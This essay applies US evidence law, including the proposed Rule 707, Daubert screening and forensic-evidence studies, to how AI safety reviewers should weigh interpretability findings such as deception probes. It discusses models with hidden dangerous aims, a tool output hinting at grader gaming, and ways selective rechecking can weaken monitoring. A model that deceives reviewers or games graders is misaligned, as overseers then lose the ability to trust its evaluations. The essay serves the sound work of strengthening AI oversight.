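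The committee received 59 written comments by the deadline. Three supported the rule without reservation, 27 supported it with changes, and 27 opposed it. Many critics thought "machine-generated" covered too much. Others thought the rule was premature, or feared that it would let parties use AI evidence without an expert. Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes* reports that Andrea Roth, a law professor at Berkeley, replied to this last criticism that "the status quo already allows this".

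On 7 May 2026 the committee decided not to advance the rule and considered three redrafts. The first required an expert to establish that the output was reliable. The second required an expert in ordinary cases but let the judge accept other proof in exceptional circumstances. The third also required an expert at trial, so that the other side would have someone to question. The committee preferred the second, which covers "artificial intelligence" instead of all machine-generated output and requires the proponent to give the other side reasonable notice.

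Under the redraft's explanatory note, if nobody can explain how a system reached its result, the judge should usually find that the proponent has not shown the method to be reliable. The proponent may overcome this by having an expert describe the system's training and produce validation studies that show a low error rate. Under the note, judges should also consider whether those studies resembled the case at hand, whether anyone independent of the developer has evaluated the system, and whether the opponent has access to it.

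Rule 707 would not bind an AI safety board, but the questions in the note fit interpretability tools well. A natural language autoencoder, for example, produces descriptions that nobody can trace to particular parts of an activation. Under the note's approach, its developer would need good error rates to make up for that, but no such rates exist yet for claims about a model's hidden motives.

Participants at the May meeting disagreed about whether courts needed the rule. The Justice Department's representative said the problem had not yet arisen and judges could already demand an expert. A federal defender said colleagues were already seeing such evidence. She said software that copies a phone's contents may need no expert, but an AI tool that searches those contents for patterns or relationships does an expert's work.

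The committee postponed the question to an autumn conference with AI specialists and trial lawyers. The conference was held in Boston on 15 October. It opened with a panel on deepfakes that included staff from OpenAI and Meta, according to Brinsa (2026) in *Proof Is Becoming a Subscription*. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the AI rules. The Standing Committee next meets on 5 January 2027, according to PolicyRisk's *Judicial Committee Schedules Another Meeting on Evidence Rules*. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) calculated in May that the rule, even if it survived, was more than three years from taking effect.

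Jeffrey Bellin, a law professor at Vanderbilt, would instead extend the hearsay rules to what an AI tells a witness, according to the abstract in Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (2026). These rules generally stop witnesses from repeating what another person told them. They already have many exceptions for statements that courts consider trustworthy, so courts would still admit some AI statements.

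### Do expert readers need a gate?

The people who read an AI developer's safety argument are usually specialists, and their position is similar to that of a judge who hears a case without a jury. In United States v. Brown (2005), an appeals court held that such a judge has less need to screen expert testimony strictly, because the same judge will decide how much weight to give it.

Specialists may overestimate their ability to set evidence aside. In a 2005 study, Andrew Wistrich, Chris Guthrie and Jeffrey Rachlinski asked judges to decide hypothetical cases, some of which included inadmissible information. Judges who saw a privileged conversation or a settlement demand often let it influence their decisions, although judges ignored some other kinds of inadmissible evidence.

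A safety review also lacks cross-examination, which Daubert relied on to expose shaky evidence. A defence lawyer might have asked Apollo's researchers how they set their probe's threshold. A reviewer reading the finished report has to think of that question alone, and may not have the code needed to answer it. The case for admitting shaky evidence is therefore weaker in a safety review than in a trial, even though reviewers are better informed than jurors.

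Some interpretability evidence is also unusually vivid. When a tool describes an activation with the words "the grader likely won't care", it is hard not to read them as the model's private thoughts. Readers are less likely to remember the tool's error rate, which may not have been measured. Excluding evidence that falls below a reliability threshold spares readers from having to discount each quotation themselves.

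Weak findings can also accumulate until they look like strong evidence. Suppose a reviewer starts with a 10% estimate that a model has a dangerous hidden aim. Six independent findings that each halve the odds would cut that estimate to about 0.2%, but six that share the same blind spot might justify a cut only to about 5%. A reviewer who discounts each finding separately can easily miss the shared blind spot.

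However, excluding a weak warning can lead a reviewer to skip a worthwhile investigation. Suppose releasing a deceptive model would do 1,000 units of damage, and an investigation that would certainly expose the deception takes resources worth 15 units. If the reviewer puts the chance of deception at 1%, the expected damage is 10 units, so investigating isn't worthwhile. A weak probe then flags the model, which doubles the odds of deception. The chance is now just under 2% and the expected damage almost 20 units, so the reviewer should investigate. Under a rule that excluded weak probes, the reviewer wouldn't have learned of the flag and wouldn't have investigated.

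A cutoff for admitting evidence also exaggerates small differences. If the limit is a 30% miss rate, a probe that misses 29% of lies gets full weight while one that misses 31% gets none, although the two are almost equally informative.

### Admitting evidence for one purpose only

Cooney and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute distinguished a weak hope for lie detectors, that they would be one useful auditing tool among several, from a strong hope, that they would support confident claims about what a model believes. The choice between excluding weak evidence and discounting it looks different for each hope.

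Discounting weak evidence is enough when a probe result is only one reason to read a transcript or run another experiment, because a mistake wastes some time and the next step will probably expose it. Excluding weak evidence makes more sense when it would support a confident claim about a model's beliefs. That claim may be the last thing a board considers before it approves a launch, and no later step would correct a mistake.

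Under Rule 105, a judge can admit evidence for one purpose and tell the jury to ignore it for any other. An AI reviewer could likewise accept a probe's flags as reasons to investigate without counting the absence of flags as proof that the model is honest. Jurors are not very good at following such instructions, and reviewers may not be either, so it would help to put the two uses in separate parts of the report.

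### Interpretability in published safety arguments

In its 2025 pilot sabotage report, Anthropic argued, without relying on interpretability evidence, that the risk of sabotage by one of its models was very low. METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, reviewed the report and agreed with its overall conclusion. So a developer could make an acceptable case about that model mainly from its behaviour and the limits of its abilities, without reading its activations.

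Readings of internal states then became a regular part of Anthropic's system cards in 2026, and the company also used them as evidence in its risk report that August. In the September and November cards, a judge model graded the readings, which is a form of weighing. No outside body had decided beforehand which readings were reliable enough to count, and for what purpose.

Readers of such a document may also struggle to tell how much its conclusion depends on the interpretability findings. Appeals courts face a similar problem when a trial judge has wrongly admitted evidence. They ask whether the error could have affected the verdict, and let the verdict stand if the error was harmless. A reviewer could ask the developer for its risk estimate with and without the findings. If the two estimates are the same, the estimate doesn't depend on the findings, and a dispute about their reliability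 can wait. If the findings lower the estimate, the developer is relying on the strong hope, and the findings should have to meet a reliability threshold before they are considered.

### Should reassurance face a higher bar than alarm?

One proposal would set a low bar for interpretability evidence that a model is dangerous and a high one for evidence that it is safe. The usual reason is that the two mistakes have unequal costs. Let p be the probability that a model is dangerous, L the loss from releasing a dangerous model and D the cost of holding back a safe one. Releasing the model is the better choice when:

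p / (1 − p) < D / L

If L is 99 times D, the reviewer should release the model only if p is below 1%. Starting from an estimate of 10%, the evidence must divide the odds of danger by more than 11. At the published miss rate, one clean reading from Apollo's probe divides the odds by about 20 and lowers the estimate to 0.6%, which would have been enough. At the corrected miss rate, it divides them by 3.7 and leaves the estimate at 2.9%. For a model that starts at 0.5%, an alarm that slightly more than doubles the odds is enough to stop the release.

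However, this calculation does not justify a separate rule for reassuring evidence. It treats a flag and a clean reading in the same way, and the 1% threshold already accounts for the fact that one kind of error does more harm than the other. A reviewer who also discounts reassuring evidence because mistakes are dangerous counts the danger twice.

Two better reasons support holding a clean reading to a higher bar than a flag. First, the miss rate behind a clean reading is harder to measure than the false positive rate behind a flag, because known lies of the right kind are scarce and ordinary honest text is plentiful. Second, the developer usually chooses what to report and benefits from a reassuring result. An alarm from the developer's own tools is more credible because it goes against the developer's interests, though an alarm from a competitor would not deserve the same credit.

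The evidence committee's working draft on deepfakes, Rule 901(c), shows how such a rule could operate. A party who claims that a recording is an AI fabrication must first produce enough evidence for a reasonable person to agree. If it does, the other side must persuade the judge that the recording is more likely than not authentic. Similarly, a critic in a safety review could raise an alarm with evidence a reasonable reviewer might accept, and the developer would then have to show that its reassurance is probably reliable.

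At the May meeting, the Justice Department's representative asked how anyone could make the initial showing that a recording is fake if deepfakes are undetectable. The committee's reporter, who drafts the rules, pointed to clues outside the recording, such as which device it came from. Critics of a closed model face the same difficulty with fewer clues, so a low standard of evidence for raising an alarm would help them only if they also had some access to the model.

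A low bar for admitting evidence would also let in many false alarms, since most alarms are wrong when deception is rare. Reviewers who investigate hundreds of false alarms may start to ignore all alarms. An alarm should therefore be enough to trigger a quick check, such as reading the transcript, but stopping a launch should require stronger evidence.

The proposal could also discourage testing. If a flag can delay a launch and a clean reading brings no benefit, a developer is better off not running the probe. A regulator could remove this incentive by requiring every developer to run an agreed set of tests and publish the results. It could also give some credit for clean readings from probes that have passed an outside qualification test, but only for the kinds of lies that test covered.

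## Uneven screening in civil and criminal cases and its lesson for AI oversight

Daubert, Joiner and Kumho Tire were all civil suits, and courts ultimately excluded the plaintiffs' expert testimony in each. Rule 702 applies equally to criminal trials, where prosecutors offer most of the expert evidence and a mistake can send someone to prison. In practice, courts seem to have screened civil plaintiffs' experts strictly and prosecutors' forensic experts loosely.

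### Counting the rulings

In *Navigating Expert Reliability*, Risinger (2000) analysed nearly 1,600 American court opinions that cited Daubert between July 1993 and August 1999, including every criminal case and about half of the civil ones. The table shows how often the side opposing an expert won.

| Who offered the expert | Federal trial courts | Federal appeals courts | State courts |
|---|---|---|---|
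| Prosecution | 1 of 12, in part | 6 of 67 | 50 of 211 |
| Criminal defendant | 28 of 42 | 44 of 54 | About three-quarters of 70 |
| Civil plaintiff | Nearly two-thirds | Nearly two-thirds | 40% |
| Civil defendant | Less than half | Slightly more than half | About 40% |

Federal trial judges rejected criminal defendants' experts about as often as civil plaintiffs' experts, so their leniency towards prosecutors is the unusual result. Even when prosecutors lost on appeal, as they did in six cases, the court usually ruled on narrower grounds. Only one of the six decisions overturned a conviction because the method, a portable breath test, was unreliable.

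The figure for prosecution experts in federal trial courts comes from 12 opinions, none of which excluded the expert completely. These opinions are not a random sample. If they were, the true exclusion rate could be as high as 22%, still far below two-thirds. But trial judges often rule on evidence without publishing an opinion, as the National Research Council (2009) pointed out in *The Admission of Forensic Science Evidence in Litigation*. A defendant who gets a prosecution expert excluded also has no reason to appeal that ruling, so few defence victories appear in published opinions.

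*The Effects of Daubert on the Admissibility of Expert Testimony* (Groscup, Penrod and colleagues, 2002) examined 693 criminal appeals from 1988 to 1998. Trial judges had admitted 95.8% of the prosecution's experts and 7.8% of the defence's. These figures mostly reflect who appeals, since nearly all the appeals came from defendants, who challenge rulings that admit a prosecution expert or exclude their own. The appeals courts moved both figures about 11 percentage points in the defendants' favour, to 85.1% and 18.8%, so the study doesn't show that these courts treated the two sides' experts differently.

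The study is better evidence that Daubert changed little in criminal cases. Trial judges had admitted 75.4% of the experts in cases decided before Daubert applied and 72.2% in later ones, a difference that was not statistically significant. In the later cases, the appeals courts wrote an average of about 1,090 words on expert testimony, of which only about 26 concerned testability, peer review, error rates or general acceptance.

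The National Research Council concluded that the legal system was "inadequate to the task" of correcting the problems in forensic science. It found that only DNA analysis had been rigorously shown to link evidence to a particular person with a high degree of certainty. It also wrote that federal appeals courts had not consistently required valid science in criminal cases.

### After the 2023 amendment

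Concern about forensic evidence was one reason for the 2023 amendment to Rule 702. The rules committee also considered a separate, stricter rule that would have required forensic experts to demonstrate their proficiency and support their claims about a match with data. Capra (2024), the committee's reporter, explains that the committee rejected the idea partly because nobody had clearly defined "forensic" and courts would probably have relied on Rule 702 anyway.

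Early counts of rulings under the amended rule mainly concern patent cases. Ta, Burns and Azih (2025), in *How Amended Rule 702 Affects Testimony In Patent Litigation*, compared all the Daubert decisions from 2022 and 2024 in patent cases in the four districts that hear the most of them. They found a "fairly limited effect", and some courts had not acknowledged the change. The consultancy CRA likewise found that the exclusion rate was only slightly higher in 2024 than in 2015 to 2023. Lawyers for Civil Justice's *The Early Returns Are In* instead reports a "major impact", based on how federal appeals courts now describe the rule. Both could be right, since appeals courts can change their language before trial judges change their habits. But Lawyers for Civil Justice represents corporations and defence lawyers, who wanted stricter screening.

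These counts cannot show whether the gap between civil and criminal cases has narrowed. A few signs suggest that prosecutors now face more resistance. The law firm Benesch reports that in United States v. Diaz (2024), a federal judge in New Mexico excluded government experts on drug trafficking and firearms because the government had not shown that their testimony would help the jury.

### Why prosecutors' experts had an easier time

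Some of the gap probably reflects real differences in the evidence. More than a third of the experts studied by Groscup and colleagues testified about police procedures, often about how drug dealers operate, which an experienced officer may well know. Defendants' experts included polygraph examiners, whom courts had good reason to doubt. Risinger accepted that he could not rule out this explanation from the raw counts. In state courts, where prosecutors lost more often, the defence victories clustered around DNA, an eye-movement test for drunkenness, and psychological "syndromes" said to identify victims of abuse.

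The quality of the evidence can't explain why courts admit testimony from firearms examiners, who claim to identify the particular gun that fired a bullet. *Judging Firearms Evidence and the Rule 702 Amendments* (2023) traces much of their success in court to an early Kentucky case, Evans v. Commonwealth. That court allowed such testimony only as a lay opinion, but by the 1970s and 1980s other courts were admitting firearms experts and citing Evans without further discussion. In 2005 Judge Nancy Gertner complained that every court since Daubert had admitted this evidence, "sometimes without any searching review". She admitted it too, but barred the expert from saying that no other gun could have fired the shots. In a later study, examiners who looked at the same items twice changed their conclusions 21% to 38% of the time.

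Judges may also favour the prosecution's science almost regardless of its quality. Rozelle suspects this in *Daubert, Schmaubert*, but presents it as a hypothesis for others to test. Cicchini (2021), in *Daubert Strategies for the Criminal Defense Bar*, reports that in at least one state, defence lawyers could not cite a single appeal in which a court had excluded a prosecution expert or allowed a defence one. Bias is only one possible cause. To isolate it, researchers would need to compare how judges treat the same evidence when different sides offer it.

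The National Academies note that a judge does not have to make findings under Rule 702 unless someone objects. A good objection to a forensic method usually requires an expert, so a party's money can affect whether the judge examines the method. In the criminal appeals that Groscup and colleagues studied, the defendant had no expert in 66% of cases and the prosecution had none in 19.5%. Defendants with privately hired lawyers did no better on admissibility than those with public defenders, but a private lawyer's client may still be unable to afford a statistician.

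Patent disputes offer a rough comparison, because both sides can usually pay for experts. Sundararaman studied nearly 1,300 rulings on experts from 2015 to 2020, most of them in patent cases, and found that judges excluded plaintiffs' and defendants' experts at similar rates. This fits the explanation based on money, although patent evidence also differs greatly from forensic evidence.

Money and precedent seem to be the best-supported explanations for the uneven screening, and they reinforce each other. If nobody can afford to challenge a method, courts keep admitting it, and each ruling that admits it makes the next challenge harder.

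Semrau fits the general pattern because he was a criminal defendant whose expert was excluded. But his case is poor evidence of bias because his scans had serious faults. The prosecution had the resources to expose them through its own statistician and a thorough cross-examination of Laken. Nobody knows what the Sixth Circuit would have done if the prosecution had offered an equally weak scan.

### Who can challenge a developer

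An AI developer produces most of the evidence, as a prosecutor does, and wants its product found safe, as a corporate defendant does. It also holds the model and decides which results to publish. If nobody can object, a weak probe result can become an accepted part of a safety argument, much as firearms testimony became accepted in court.

| Possible challenger | What it can usually examine | What may stop it |
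|---|---|---|
| Outside evaluator working with the developer | Unpublished documents, answers to questions and sometimes the model | The developer sets the terms |
| Regulator | Whatever the law lets it demand | Too few specialists or too little computing power |
| Independent critic | Published documents and the model's ordinary answers | No access to a closed model's activations or unpublished scores |

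METR's review of Anthropic's 2025 pilot sabotage report shows what an invited evaluator can do. According to METR, Anthropic gave it redacted and unredacted drafts and other materials, then more unpublished evidence in writing and in conversation. Both the report and the review changed as a result. METR mainly objected that Claude Opus 4 could in theory be doing "instinctual" misaligned reasoning that Anthropic's tests would not make obvious. It also thought some of the report's conclusions might be overconfident.

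An evaluator with access only to documents can find a weak argument but may miss a faulty measurement, such as the miscalibrated threshold in Apollo's probe, which was in the code. An invited evaluator also depends on the developer for its next invitation, whereas a defence lawyer does not need the prosecutor's permission to cross-examine.

Critics who ask courts for access often fail. Cen, Ismael and Zheng (2026), in *Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof*, found 24 proceedings in which defendants sought the source code of TrueAllele, a DNA program similar to STRmix. Courts refused to order disclosure in 21 of them. In one California case, the court reasoned that published descriptions and validation studies were enough, although the program's developer had produced much of that evidence.

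A New Jersey court reached the opposite conclusion in State v. Pickett (2021). It noted that the developer had written six of the seven peer-reviewed validation studies. The defence could also point to FST, a similar program with an undocumented step that left out certain DNA data and could overstate the likelihood of guilt. Outsiders discovered this step only because a judge in an earlier case had ordered the release of FST's code.

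Cen and colleagues call this problem a "Catch-22", because challengers need access to find evidence of a flaw but can't get access without that evidence. They list seven things challengers tend to lack: models, data, documentation, logs, expertise, computing power and infrastructure. They also argue that one kind of access can often replace another. For example, a challenger who cannot inspect a model might learn enough from user logs and many test questions.

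That works better for claims about behaviour than for claims about a model's internals, because ordinary questions cannot reveal a closed model's activations. Cen and colleagues suggest that the legal claim in a lawsuit should help determine how much access a party gets. A safety review could apply the same idea to the developer's claims. A developer that relies on a probe would have to let a challenger test it, while one that relies only on behaviour would not have to give access to the model's activations.

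### A clean reading and a flag of equal strength

Suppose a test for hidden dishonesty flags 80% of dishonest sales assistants and 20% of honest ones. A flag multiplies the odds of dishonesty by four and a clean reading divides them by four, so the two results are equally strong evidence. If a reviewer starts with a 50% estimate that an assistant is dishonest, a flag raises it to 80% and a clean reading lowers it to 20%.

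Suppose the car dealer's supplier runs the test just before launch. If the reading is clean, the supplier has little reason to question it and puts it in the report. If the test flags the assistant, the supplier's engineers will ask whether the assistant was role-playing, whether the labels were right and whether the threshold was too low. These are good questions, but they apply equally to the clean reading.

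Rechecking only the flagged results also makes a clean result weaker evidence of honesty. Suppose the supplier repeats the test after every flag and reports the model as clean if the second reading is clean. If the errors in the two readings are independent, a dishonest assistant now passes 36% of the time (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.2) and an honest one 96% of the time. A pass divides the odds of dishonesty by only 2.7, so the reviewer's estimate of the probability of dishonesty should fall to 27% instead of 20%. The supplier may believe that it has made the test more accurate, and a reader who sees only the final result can't tell whether the test was repeated.

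The bias can also run the other way. A campaigner who retests only the models that came up clean, and reports any flag, makes those flags weaker evidence by the same amount. A reviewer might openly decide to hold reassuring evidence to a higher standard, but that is different from checking whichever result somebody dislikes.

### Safeguards and their costs

Using the same checklist for flags and clean readings is the simplest safeguard. It adds work, because most readings are clean. If a developer runs 200 tests and gets ten flags, checking every result takes twenty times as much work as checking only the flags, while checking the flags and ten randomly chosen clean readings takes twice as much. If a fifth of the clean readings were faulty, that sample would have about a 90% chance of including at least one faulty reading. The checkers should also judge the method before they learn the result,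 which requires someone else to withhold the result until then.

A funded challenger would do more than a checklist, which covers only the faults that somebody has already thought of. The challenger would need specialists, computing power and secure access to the model, and the work might delay a launch. Each additional person with access also makes a leak more likely. If the developer chooses and pays the challenger, it has a reason to be gentle. A regulator could choose the challenger and charge developers a levy, but would probably need new legal powers.

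Reviewers should also give written reasons for accepting or rejecting each important result, including results that show no problem. This takes time, and the reasons may reveal confidential methods or help people suing the developer. Redaction can reduce these risks, and METR judged that Anthropic's redactions to its 2025 report were justified on balance. Written reasons for every decision would let someone later repeat Risinger's count for AI reviews without guessing at unrecorded rulings.
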